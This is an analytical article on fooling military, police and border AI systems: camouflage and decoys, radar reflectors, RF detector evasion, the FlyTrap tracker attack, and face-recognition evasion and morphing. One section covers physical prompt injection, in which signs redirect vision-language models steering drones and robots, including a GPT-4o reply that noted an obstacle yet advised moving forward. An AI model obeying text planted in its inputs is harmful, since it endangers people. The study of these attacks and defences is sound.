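A satellite picture from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across its wings and the top of its fuselage. Later pictures show tyres on other types of aircraft. The base is about 300 miles (480 km) from the Ukrainian border, and Ukrainian drones had already attacked it many times.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) defends an explanation the site had proposed the year before, that the tyres are meant to confuse seekers that compare a missile's camera image with a stored library of targets. Tyres spoil the match by changing the aircraft's appearance. Some observers had thought that they might give physical protection instead. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles with infrared imaging seekers, and around the same time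 it began using a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly has one too. Tyres are a more plausible countermeasure than paint against such seekers, because rubber warms and cools differently from the metal underneath.

The site used the word "confirms" because of remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at an event in Washington on 13 September 2024. The event is recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). Moore called the tyres a classic unclassified example and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane.

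That is good evidence that tyres can confuse some models, but weaker evidence about Russia. Moore was describing how models behave, and her quoted remarks give no error rate. Her command is responsible for the Middle East, not Ukraine. Her colleague Michael Foster, in a separate interview for DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, called defeating AI only the "presumed" point of the tyres. It is unclear whether the missiles that threatened Engels used neural networks or simpler image matching, and the two may fail in different ways. No public record shows a missile missing a bomber because of the tyres.

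### Decoys

Paint and tyres are meant to cause false negatives, while decoys are meant to cause false positives, so that the enemy attacks or investigates something worthless. Russia has painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels and, at one naval base, the outline of a submarine with a fake sail (the tower on top). The War Zone thinks these are most likely meant to lure imaging seekers away from the real targets. Photographs show the paint, but its purpose is inferred and its effect is unknown.

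Flying decoys are better documented. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed Russian drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that have accompanied armed Shahed drones since 2024. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a radar reflector that gives a small drone an echo close to a Shahed's. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. He puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. He served in a Ukrainian command post and later founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

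At his prices, the defender's cost depends heavily on its weapons. Suppose 100 drones arrive, half of them decoys, and the defender cannot tell them apart and fires one interceptor at each. If each interceptor costs \$500,000, the defender spends \$25 million shooting at decoys that cost Russia at most \$500,000 in total. With the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs \$2,500, the defender spends \$125,000. If the decoys cost Russia anywhere near the upper limit, the cheaper interceptor turns the exchange in Ukraine's favour, although the decoys still use up interceptors that the defender may need later.

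The Gerbera and the Parodiya are built to resemble a Shahed on radar, which is different from fooling a model that classifies images. Maurin writes that the effect of deception on automated classifiers is his proposal, not an observed result. The deception he saw at first hand was a fake radio call that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker. He expects that a new decoy might fool an enemy system at first, but that the system would recognise it once trained on confirmed examples. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in remarks quoted by The War Zone that an inflatable F-35 was no longer enough, because algorithms would discount it immediately unless it also imitated a real aircraft's signature and daily activity.

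Hiding is usually cheaper than using decoys, because a coat of paint costs little and every false alarm needs another decoy. A hidden truck means one missed target for the other side, which may not matter much unless the target is valuable. A flood of decoys can do far more harm by wasting weapons and the time of the people who review detections. Zhang and colleagues warn that enough false positives could force a military to ignore its AI system. But they studied only hiding and left decoys for later work, so their conclusion that adversarial attacks pose less risk than academic research implies does not cover decoys.

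Paint and decoys can reinforce each other, because a defender who lowers the decision threshold to detect striped trucks will also mistake more decoys for real targets.

### How long a trick lasts

RAND's report compares this contest with the one over radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. Zhang and colleagues adapt an older military model of decision-making into a three-step cycle.

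| Step | What the model's owner has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is fooling the model | Highly variable |
| Decide | Develop a software fix, a countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Deploy | Install the fix and train people | Hours for software, weeks for people |

A false negative raises no alarm, so the time it takes to discover one is unpredictable. Someone has to find it by luck, in a spot check, or through a statistical alert, such as a sudden drop in the number of trucks counted on a busy road. The striped trucks were unusually easy to discover because photographs of them were on social media within days. A less conspicuous change, such as a slightly different shade of green, could go unnoticed for much longer.

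Retraining closes the gap by adding striped trucks to the training pictures. Humphreys expects this to take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again. Each new pattern then works until the next fix arrives. If the painters change the pattern every $R$ days and the other side needs $L$ days to notice it and field a fix, the share of time for which the paint works is

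$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{L}{R}\right)$$

This assumes that every new pattern works at first and that each fix defeats it completely. If the pattern changes every 30 days and each fix takes 7 days, the paint works 23% of the time. If each fix takes six months, the paint works all the time, because the pattern changes before the fix arrives.

Moore, of US Central Command, gave six months as an example of too slow a response, since the enemy could replace the tyres with something else the next day. Her command therefore asked companies for tools that would let analysts with little technical training build their own vision models in seven days or less, according to DefenseScoop. That goal does not include the time it takes to notice the problem, and the officials said they might not award any contract.

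Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, calling it "often trivial" to update a model once its owner has detected an attack. The disagreement is partly over what counts as an update. Retraining may be quick once the labelled pictures exist, but in the process Foster wants to replace, users send a request to outside developers and wait. RAND's time scales are also estimates for a simplified diagram, not measurements from a real military organisation.

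Synthetic pictures might shorten the cycle, because software can paint stripes on simulated trucks before anyone has collected thousands of photographs. Newdick points out that developers can train models quickly in a digital environment, but he is unsure how hard it would be to prepare for an unlimited variety of patterns. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on stripes may start flagging logos on civilian vehicles or printing on buildings.

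It is uncertain whether the cycle has begun. RFE/RL suggests that the patterns may be evolving, because a truck with swirls appeared after the zebra stripes. But Newdick's article of 1 June shows both patterns, so they may come from different units. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he would not give specifics. Infobae also reports his claim that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, for which he offered no public evidence.

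### Radar reflectors

Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes received at many positions into a picture, which is much sharper than its small antenna could produce from one place. It works at night, can penetrate vegetation and is unaffected by visible colours. Changing the picture requires changing the echoes, and the simplest way to do that is with a corner reflector, a set of metal faces at right angles that sends a pulse back towards the radar and appears as a bright spot.

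Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of small reflectors on a detector that finds military vehicles in radar images. They trained it to locate and identify ten types of vehicle, using images that another researcher had pasted into larger radar scenes. Then they digitally added a reflector's echo to the centre of each vehicle, and the detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. After they retrained it on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56%.

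Mean average precision builds on the average precision that Woo and Lee used for roof patches. In its simplest form, the calculation ranks the detector's reports of one vehicle type by score and works out, at each correct report, what share of the reports so far are right. Suppose that a scene contains two tanks of the same type, and the detector makes a correct report at 0.9, a false one at 0.8 and another correct one at 0.6. The share is 1/1 at the first tank and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is

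$$\frac{1 + 0.67}{2} \approx 0.83$$

If a reflector hides the second tank, that tank contributes zero and the average falls to 0.5. The average also falls to 0.5 if the detector finds the second tank but gives it the wrong type. The final score is the mean over all ten types. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean the detector found 57% of the vehicles, and the drop to 32% could include many vehicles it found but misnamed. A commander who only wants to know where vehicles are would have much less trouble with a misnamed vehicle than a hidden one.

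When the researchers scattered reflectors at random across the scenes, the score stayed at 57%. This suggests that the damage came from changing the vehicle's own echo. It also suggests that bare reflectors made poor decoys for this detector, since many false detections would have lowered the score.

The researchers measured the recovery to 56% on the same trick they had used to retrain the detector, a single reflector at the centre of the vehicle. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could obscure a scene completely, or any physical reflectors.

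Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide, even if the model is not retrained. Bright spots in a radar image usually mean man-made objects, and simple software can find them without any AI. A commander who sees one may send a drone with a camera or ask a person to look. Striped paint has the same drawback. Someone with the equipment to transmit false radar echoes could also hide a vehicle from the human analyst, so Zhang and colleagues see no operational reason to fool only the model.

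### False signals for drone detectors

Some systems that protect airports and military sites detect drones by picking up their radio transmissions. Software turns the received signal into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side, frequency along the other, and brightness showing signal strength. An ordinary object detector then draws boxes around the bursts of radio signal and labels them with the type of drone. Because the detector works on a picture, it can have the same weaknesses as a detector used to find trucks.

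Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, used a second transmitter to hide a drone from a detector that analyzes radio spectrograms. The transmitter broadcast a computed signal, weaker than the drone's own, that made the detector miss one type of drone while still reporting the others. Jamming would drown out every signal and alert the operator, but under this attack the detector appears to be working. In digital tests, random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the signal's structure mattered and not just its power.

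They then transmitted the signal in an office, targeting one type of consumer drone, with the receiver 3, 5 or 7 m away. The five detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the target drone's signals without the attack, and at least 71.5% with it. In 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, they missed 99% or more during the attack. They missed no more than 18.3% of the other drones' signals.

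These results depend on an attacker who knows a lot. The researchers computed the signal against stand-in versions of all five detector designs, trained on separate recordings from the same collection. When they left the design under attack out of this set in a digital test, average precision for the target drone fell from 0.90–0.98 to 0.33–0.64, a serious loss but far from complete suppression. The attack also worked unevenly on other drones. For one, two of the five detectors still had an average precision of 0.90 or more in the digital test, and Gazit and colleagues report over-the-air results only for the drone on which the attack worked well.

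The researchers call the work a proof of concept because the drones were switched on but idle, stayed at fixed distances and did not change channel. In flight, a drone's movement and channel changes would alter how the two signals combine at the receiver, and the test did not show how much of the effect would remain.

Drone crews in Ukraine already have a simpler way to avoid radio detectors. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that Ukraine has gone back to guiding some drones through fibre-optic cables to escape jamming. These drones need no radio link, so detectors that rely on picking one up can't detect them.

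## Drones that follow a target or take instructions from language models

When software flies a drone as well as analysing its video, a misplaced box around a target or a wrong answer from a language model can move the drone before anyone reviews the error. Researchers have shown this with consumer drones that follow people and with experimental systems in which a language model controls where the drone goes.

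### How a box steers a drone

Many consumer drones, and some that police use, can follow a person without a pilot. The operator selects the person on a screen, and the software stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new frame, a model called a single-object tracker searches near the last position for the best match to the template, then outputs a box and a score. Unlike a detector, it doesn't have to classify the object.

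The flight software turns the drone or changes its height to keep the box around the person in the middle of the picture. It moves the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. When the person walks away, the box shrinks, so the drone advances until the box returns to its original size. This method needs only one ordinary camera and no measurement of distance.

In a simple camera, a person of height $s$ at distance $d$ appears $p$ pixels tall:

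$$p = \frac{f s}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length, measured in pixels. If the drone starts at its intended distance $d_0$, it will try to keep the box $f s / d_0$ pixels tall. Now suppose that the tracker reports a box only $k$ times as tall as it should be. The drone advances until the reported box has its original height:

$$k\,\frac{f s}{d} = \frac{f s}{d_0}, \quad\text{so}\quad d = k\,d_0$$

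If $d_0$ is 10 m and $k$ is 0.5, a person who is 200 pixels tall in the image at 10 m gets a box only 100 pixels tall. The drone flies forward until the box is 200 pixels tall and settles at 5 m, where the person is 400 pixels tall in the image.

The fraction $k$ is a ratio of heights, not areas. A box of the same shape with half the area is 0.71 times as tall, so it would bring the drone only to 7.1 m. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced this attack, defines shrinkage by area but treats it as a ratio of lengths in its proof, so some of its thresholds seem more severe than they are.

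If $k$ stays constant, the drone stops at the new distance. But $k$ can fall as the camera gets a closer view. Suppose the drone starts at 10 m and $k$ is 0.5, which sends it towards 5 m. If $k$ has dropped to 0.3 when it gets there, the drone continues towards 3 m, and if $k$ is 0.1 at 3 m, it continues towards 1 m. The drone stops only where $k$ equals $d/d_0$. If $k$ is always smaller than that, the drone keeps going until it hits something.

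### FlyTrap

Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, printed umbrellas with patterns computed to mislead a drone's tracking software. When the person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, the tracker shrinks the box it draws around its target to a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer. This may let the attacker capture the drone. Other attacks on trackers make the drone lose its target, but an operator can select the target again.

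The researchers assume that the drone is within 20 m, which is typical for consumer drones following a person and close enough for the person to notice it. They also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the tracker, which an attacker might get by buying the same drone and reverse-engineering it. They set three distances as goals: 9 m, the range of a net gun; 6 m, the range of an earlier attack that projects light at a drone's stereo cameras; and 0.5 m, close enough to hit the drone.

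For the white-box test, the researchers built a drone and ran four trackers on it, testing six combinations of tracker and umbrella. Runs started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m. All six combinations brought the drone within 9 m every time, but this result is the least informative because some runs began inside that range. Five combinations always brought it to 6 m. Only the two umbrellas designed to keep working as the drone approached brought it to 0.5 m, and they did so every time.

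The drone did not fly in these tests. For safety, a researcher carried it towards the umbrella until the reported box returned to its original size. The tests confirm that the tracker and the geometry behave as predicted, but they leave out wind, momentum and any software that would stop a real drone before a collision. The sample is also small, and seven successes out of seven would still happen about 5% of the time if the true success rate were 65%.

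The black-box tests used real flights by three commercial drones, with ten flights for each model. The value of $k$ in this table comes from the formula above and shows how much the box would have to shrink.

| Drone | Starting distance | Goal | $k$ needed | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 9 m | 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 m | 0.50 | 3 of 10 |
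| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 0.5 m | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 | 8 of 10 |

Xie and colleagues suspect that the Neo and the HoverAir crashed because they lack some of the tracking checks in the Mini 4 Pro. But these two drones also had a much shorter distance to close, and the test can't separate the two explanations. A box a quarter of its proper height is enough to bring a drone from 2 m to 0.5 m, while the Mini 4 Pro's box would have had to shrink to about one twenty-fourth of its proper height.

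Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten repeated tests. This is a useful control because an umbrella is shorter than a person, so any umbrella could draw the drone closer if the tracker boxed only the umbrella. Another printed umbrella with a similar range of brightness also failed. These results are better evidence that the pattern itself matters than most of the roof-patch studies provide.

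The team also tested the patterns on trackers they weren't designed for. On a strict frame-by-frame measure, scores fell from 53.6% to 4.0% for the patterns that pulled hardest and from 33.9% to 13.1% for simpler ones. An attacker who doesn't know which tracker a drone uses may have to accept a weaker pull.

### Range, angle and countermeasures

In video from a phone camera, the umbrellas worked well up to 20 m, and some still had an effect at 30 to 40 m. The researchers measured the effect of angle only in simulation. Pointing the umbrella up to about 10 degrees off target made little difference, but success fell sharply by 30 degrees. A person can probably aim that well at a drone they have seen, but not at one they haven't noticed, or at two drones on opposite sides with one umbrella.

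Existing defences don't fit trackers well. Adversarial training and methods with mathematical guarantees mostly protect models that assign labels, and Xie and colleagues know of no version made for single-object trackers. One method cleans each frame before tracking, but it is too slow for a drone in flight. Checking whether the tracker's box around the target behaves consistently over time caught many of the basic attacks, but the team also designed patterns to evade these checks.

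The attack works because the drone judges distance by size, so measuring distance directly would address the cause. If the box implies 10 m and a laser rangefinder reads 5 m, the software can stop the drone. Stereo cameras could also measure distance, although the projected-light attack shows that someone nearby may be able to interfere with them. An attentive operator might also notice the attack, since the Mini 4 Pro's controller displayed the shrunken box while it was happening.

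UC Irvine (2026) says that criminals could use the method to evade police drones, and that stalking victims could use it to get rid of a drone harassing them. The researchers told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. DJI confirmed this to Military.com for *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), but declined to discuss the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". It did list public safety among their proper uses, so the finding is relevant to police even if the drones are used only as DJI intends.

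### Text in the scene as an instruction

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. In an experimental drone, that text can determine where the aircraft goes. During an emergency landing, for example, the drone's software might send the model a picture of two roofs and a prompt to choose the one free of people and obstacles. The model outputs "left" or "right", and ordinary flight software flies the drone to that roof. Researchers hope the general knowledge in such models will help drones handle situations that are missing from their training pictures.

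The model converts the picture into the same kind of numerical representation it uses for words, and processes the two together. It cannot reliably distinguish the operator's words from words painted on a roof. If a sign labels the roof as safe, the model may treat this as a fact or even as an order. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider changes what a model does by adding text to its input.

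A misleading sign works mainly through the meaning of its words, while a patch usually means nothing to a person. A language model can follow a written order, which an ordinary detector can't, and the order may work in several languages. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) redirected a driving model with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. But bystanders can also read a sign, which makes it easier to discover than a subtle change to a pattern.

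Burbano and colleagues also tried a computed patch on the landing task. It caused the wrong choice in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and in 40% when it covered 64%. Signs succeeded much more often, but the results are not directly comparable because the team tested the patch on a different model, LLaVA-1.6.

### CHAI's results

Burbano and colleagues tested their signs on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model whose weights are public. In the landing task, the attacker put a sign on a crowded roof to make the drone land there instead of on an empty one. In the aerial tracking task, the drone searched for a car from a particular police department. A detector picked out the cars, and the language model decided whether each one matched. The attacker labelled a civilian car with the department's name.

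For both tasks, the team used simulated pictures and added the signs digitally. They then printed signs and photographed them with a small ground robot's camera. Another vehicle blocked the robot's path, so the correct command was to stop, but the sign said to go ahead. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
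|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing, simulated | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Aerial tracking, simulated | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Ground robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Ground robot, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for aerial tracking, but the averages in its detailed results, shown here, are slightly lower. The claim of at least 87% on a real robot applies only to GPT-4o. InternVL also made the same mistakes more often when no sign was present, and subtracting those leaves an effect of only 25 to 37 percentage points on the robot.

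The signs also worked on simulated pictures that the team had not used to design them. The success rates were 71.4% for landing and 91.0% for tracking with GPT-4o, and 52.2% and 66.5% with InternVL. In a separate simulation, the model's choice controlled the drone's flight. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but flew to the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs when there was one.

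In one reply to an image from the robot's camera, GPT-4o mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested this was safe. The model had recognised the obstacle correctly, so a better detector would not have prevented the mistake.

In the tracking test, the text on the car was a false description, not a command. The attack was therefore closer to a decoy than to taking control of the drone, although the researchers call it "command hijacking". False police markings could fool a person too. The attacker also needed to know what the drone was looking for. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the task and the system's standing instructions, and can practise on the model beforehand.

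In the landing test with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Optimising the signs' appearance as well raised the success rate to 72.8%. A sign's appearance therefore matters as well as its wording, and an improvised sign would probably do worse than the headline figures.

### Newer models and longer distances

Two studies from 2026 tested related attacks on other models, and their results differ widely. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker doesn't know what the user has asked. They tested ten models in simulation, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1 and Claude 3.5, and six on a real ground vehicle. On the vehicle, average success ranged from 80% to 98%. But they counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared anywhere in the reply,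 which is easier than making a vehicle do something dangerous.

The attack worked much better when the camera had a clear view of the sign. On the real vehicle, it succeeded 81–99% of the time at 1 m, depending on the model, but 5–36% of the time at 5 m. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, it succeeded at most 31% of the time. In the simulated city, six models followed the sign in 72–98% of cases when the object carrying it filled 13% of the picture, but in no more than 8% when the object filled 3%.

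If a drone looking down photographs an area of ground 100 m by 75 m, an object that fills 3% of the picture would cover 225 m², or 15 m by 15 m. At that size, the attack mostly failed in the simulated city. The required size would be smaller if the drone zoomed in on each vehicle before sending a picture to the model. A higher-resolution camera might also help the model read smaller text.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mainly asked the models to edit images and plan a household robot's actions, and checked whether text in the picture changed the plan. Some of the text was helpful, such as a warning that an appliance was out of use.

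In the baseline for the defence tests, GPT-5 never followed misleading text, but it followed helpful text in only 3.7% of cases. Gemini followed 5.5% of the misleading text and 45.3% of the helpful text, while the older GPT-4o followed 8.0% and 65.0%. GPT-5 could read the text but rarely used it in its plans. Ignoring text protects against false signs, but it would be dangerous if a sign correctly said that a road was closed.

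The low rates for misleading text are compatible with CHAI's results. In CHAI's landing task, the operator asked which roof was safe, and the text on the sign answered that question. In many of Chang's tests, the text contradicted an explicit instruction from the user, which may have made the model less likely to follow the text. Chang and colleagues also generally used simpler text, though some of their more elaborate wording raised GPT-4o's average for misleading text to 28.7%. Their data set includes emergency landings, and they report that both the weakness and their defence carried over from simulation to physical equipment.

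Their defence uses one model to list the text in the scene, another to decide whether to follow that text or the user, and a third to write the plan. With it, all seven models tested followed misleading text in at most 3.3% of cases. Six followed helpful text in at least 90% of cases, but DeepSeek's model did so in only 38%. A filter that removed every sign would also have stopped the attacks, but it would have removed the useful warnings too.

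None of the three studies covers a model released in 2026. Chang and colleagues found that models with better perception tended to respond more to both helpful and misleading text, but GPT-5 did not fit that pattern. It is therefore hard to predict from these results whether newer models are safer.

### Military drones

Distance is the biggest obstacle to using FlyTrap against a military drone. Xie and colleagues mention Skydio police drones whose zoom camera can read number plates from about 250 m and follow a vehicle from 4.8 km. If a drone kept 250 m from a person and the attack halved the height of the box, the drone would still stop 125 m away. To bring it within 9 m, $k$ would have to fall to 0.036. A drone with a zoom lens might also correct the size of the box by zooming in instead of flying closer.

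An attack drone such as the Hornet flies into its target, so pulling it closer achieves nothing. The position of the tracking box would matter more than its size, because a drone that steers towards the centre of a misplaced box could miss. FlyTrap's umbrellas were meant to shrink the box around a point on the umbrella, so their success is little evidence of whether an attack drone would miss.

Many military drones also carry thermal cameras, which would probably show little of a printed pattern or sign, just as they show little of the stripes on Russian trucks. A laser rangefinder would measure distance without relying on the box the software draws around the target. Neither sensor helps if the software doesn't use it, and a drone that switches to its ordinary camera for tracking could still be vulnerable. The FlyTrap results apply most directly to consumer drones that soldiers or police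 buy off the shelf.

FlyTrap's strongest results required full knowledge of the tracker. An opponent can get this more easily from a drone sold in shops than from a military one, unless they recover a military drone after a crash. CHAI needed only black-box access to the model. If a military drone used a commercial vision-language model, an opponent might be able to practise on the same model through its public service. Burbano and colleagues did not test models adapted to a particular job, so it is unclear how well an attack developed this way would work on a model the military had retrained.

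## Face recognition: evasion, impersonation and morphing

A face matcher has to tell individuals apart, including people who were not in its training images, whereas an object detector only has to recognise a type of object, such as a truck. Researchers have made matchers fail with printed patches, face paint and phone screens, but their recent tests used volunteers or photographs, not people walking past a police camera. At borders the bigger concern is morphing, which blends two people's faces into one image that can let both use the same passport.

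### From a face to a vector

Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe how software turns a picture of a face into a template, which is typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The software finds the face, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. This alignment raised the accuracy of the well-known matcher FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63%. A neural network then converts the aligned face into the template. The template is a vector, so it has a direction and a length, like an arrow. Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of the same person produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction.

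Many matchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the result. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose that templates have just three numbers, the stored one is (2, 1, 2) and the decision threshold is 0.70. A street camera produces (2, 2, 0) for the same person:

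$$\frac{2 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0}{3 \times 2.83} \approx 0.71$$

The system raises an alert. If something on the person's face changes the new template to (1.8, 2.2, 0), the similarity falls to 0.68 and the system does not raise one. This shift is only a tenth of the vector's length.

An attack that works on a poor picture may fail on a good one, because the similarity starts higher. If the camera had produced (2, 2, 1), the similarity would have been 0.89, and the same shift would have lowered it only to 0.86.

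### One comparison or thousands

A passport gate does one-to-one verification, which compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. A watchlist or database search is one-to-many and compares a face with every stored template. A false match in one of every 10,000 comparisons between strangers may be acceptable at a gate, but the same rate against the Met's watchlist of about 17,000 people would produce an average of 1.7 false matches per passer-by. Limiting false alerts to one per 6,000 faces with a list that long would require a false match rate of about one in 100 million comparisons.

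For a given model, the only way to reduce false matches that far is to raise the threshold. This makes evasion easier, because a wanted person's score starts closer to the threshold. It also makes impersonation harder, because the impostor needs a higher score.

Searches of recorded images often return a ranked list of the closest candidates for an investigator to check. A low score may not be enough to evade such a search, because the person drops off the list only if enough other people score higher. This is more likely in a large database.

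### What each manipulation exploits

Evasion exploits the narrow gap between a genuine match's score and the threshold for acceptance. Impersonation works because a matcher accepts any face close enough to the stored one. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a mask, a printed photograph or a replayed video, which it may not distinguish from a living face. Morphing exploits the passport application process, since many offices let applicants supply their own photographs.

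These categories overlap. A silicone mask, for example, can hide the wearer or imitate someone else. How much each manipulation matters depends on where police or border agencies use the face matcher.

| Manipulation | Live street cameras | Searches of police databases | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The main concern, because a missed person triggers no alert | Also important, but a ranked list may still include the person | Useful against a watchlist, but at a gate a failed match sends the traveller to an officer |
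| Impersonation | Little use, except to cause false alerts | Could direct investigators to the wrong person | A serious risk at gates without staff |
| Mask or replayed image | A mask can hide someone, but nearby officers may notice it | Matters if the person wore the mask when filmed | A serious risk at gates without staff |
| Morph | Little effect on a watchlist of custody photographs, which police take themselves | Matters if the database includes photographs that people supplied | The main concern when someone applies for a passport |

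### Patches, phone screens and face paint

Wearable attacks on face recognition are about ten years old. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter printed computed patterns on eyeglass frames that made neural networks misidentify the wearer, sometimes as a chosen celebrity. But these networks assigned every face to one of a fixed set of people, while current matchers compare templates and can handle anyone whose photograph is added later.

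Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested a patch worn on the face. They computed the patch with a black-box attack, using only the similarity scores from ArcFace, a widely used open matcher. This took at least 10,000 queries, which an attacker could make at home on a copy of an open matcher.

Ten people wearing the patch walked towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63–72% of video frames, and FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to compute the patch, did so in 92–99%. FaceNet's higher rate may partly reflect a weakness to any face covering. In a digital test, a plain grey rectangle defeated ArcFace in 2.3% of comparisons and FaceNet in 15.9%. A piece of a stranger's photograph in the same place defeated ArcFace in 5.7% and FaceNet in 68.2%. The computed patch defeated ArcFace in 80.7%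 and FaceNet in 86.4%, so the computation mattered much more against ArcFace. The researchers did not report results for a plain patch in the physical test.

These rates don't show how often a watchlist would miss someone. A passer-by appears in many frames, and a match in any one of them can trigger an alert. If ArcFace failed in 66% of frames and each failure were independent, it would fail in all of ten frames only 1.6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster in consecutive frames, as they do with roof patches. The study also compared faces with collections of reference photographs without applying a police alert threshold, so a wanted person's own photograph could be the best match and still score too low for an alert.

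In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack on a commercial face-recognition camera. Five volunteers held a phone near their faces while it displayed patterns computed for them. The camera failed to identify them in 48% of trials with one version of the attack and 56% with the other. Three earlier attacks, displayed on the phone in the same way, succeeded in 24–28% of trials. The researchers tried each method 125 times, but on only five people, so the rates could be quite different for another group. They say the camera still recognised people when the screen was black, white or showed a random pattern, but they give no rates.

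The effect on Face++, a commercial online service, was smaller. The similarity between each person's picture with and without the pattern was 0.755 for one version of the attack and 0.777 for the other, compared with 0.784–0.804 for the earlier attacks. The researchers did not report a threshold for Face++, so it is unclear whether any of these scores would have prevented a match.

The best-controlled study is *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), which tested face paint. The researchers took 1,120 photographs of 20 people with bare faces, a random pattern or one of two computed patterns, and tested ten open matchers on them. Average accuracy was 99.5% with bare faces, 94.9% with the random pattern, and 80.2% and 82.8% with the computed ones. The random pattern lowered accuracy by only about a quarter as much as the more effective computed pattern. In Woo and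 Lee's study of patterns on car roofs, by contrast, a random pattern produced most of the effect.

Accuracy varied widely between matchers. One version of FaceNet fell to 48.7%, while five of the ten matchers stayed above 90% with both computed patterns. Simulation had exaggerated the effect, with average accuracy of 26.2% when the researchers used an image generator to add the stronger pattern to photographs.

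The photographs were clear and evenly lit, and the researchers tuned each matcher's threshold using bare-faced pictures of the same people, which made the attack harder. A police force has to choose its threshold without such pictures. Several participants said they could not unlock their phones while wearing a computed pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use stricter thresholds, and think the paint might work better against searches of very large databases for the same reason.

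### A reflection in front of the camera

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, claim to have simultaneously defeated a face matcher, a spoof detector (software that checks for a mask or replayed image) and a morph detector. They used glass to reflect one person's face over another's, so the camera recorded a mixture of the two. They tested the attack on photographs of 100 people, displayed on a laptop and filmed with a phone, rather than on living people.

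The researchers tested five matchers at a threshold at which 5% of comparisons between strangers would match. The matchers accepted the mixture as the intended person in 0.5–9.3% of frames. The paper's highest impersonation rate, 32.75% for ArcFace, consists mostly of matches to a third person whose face was not in the mixture. The reflection may not have caused all of these third-person matches, because one ordinary photograph compared with 100 strangers would produce about five false matches at this threshold.

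At a stricter threshold, with a 1% false match rate, a newer matcher called buffalo_l accepted the intended person in 7.3% of frames, but at least once in 27 of the 100 videos. The per-video result is more worrying for an unattended kiosk, where an attacker can keep trying and needs only one accepted frame. The researchers did not report results at the much stricter threshold that a passport gate would normally use.

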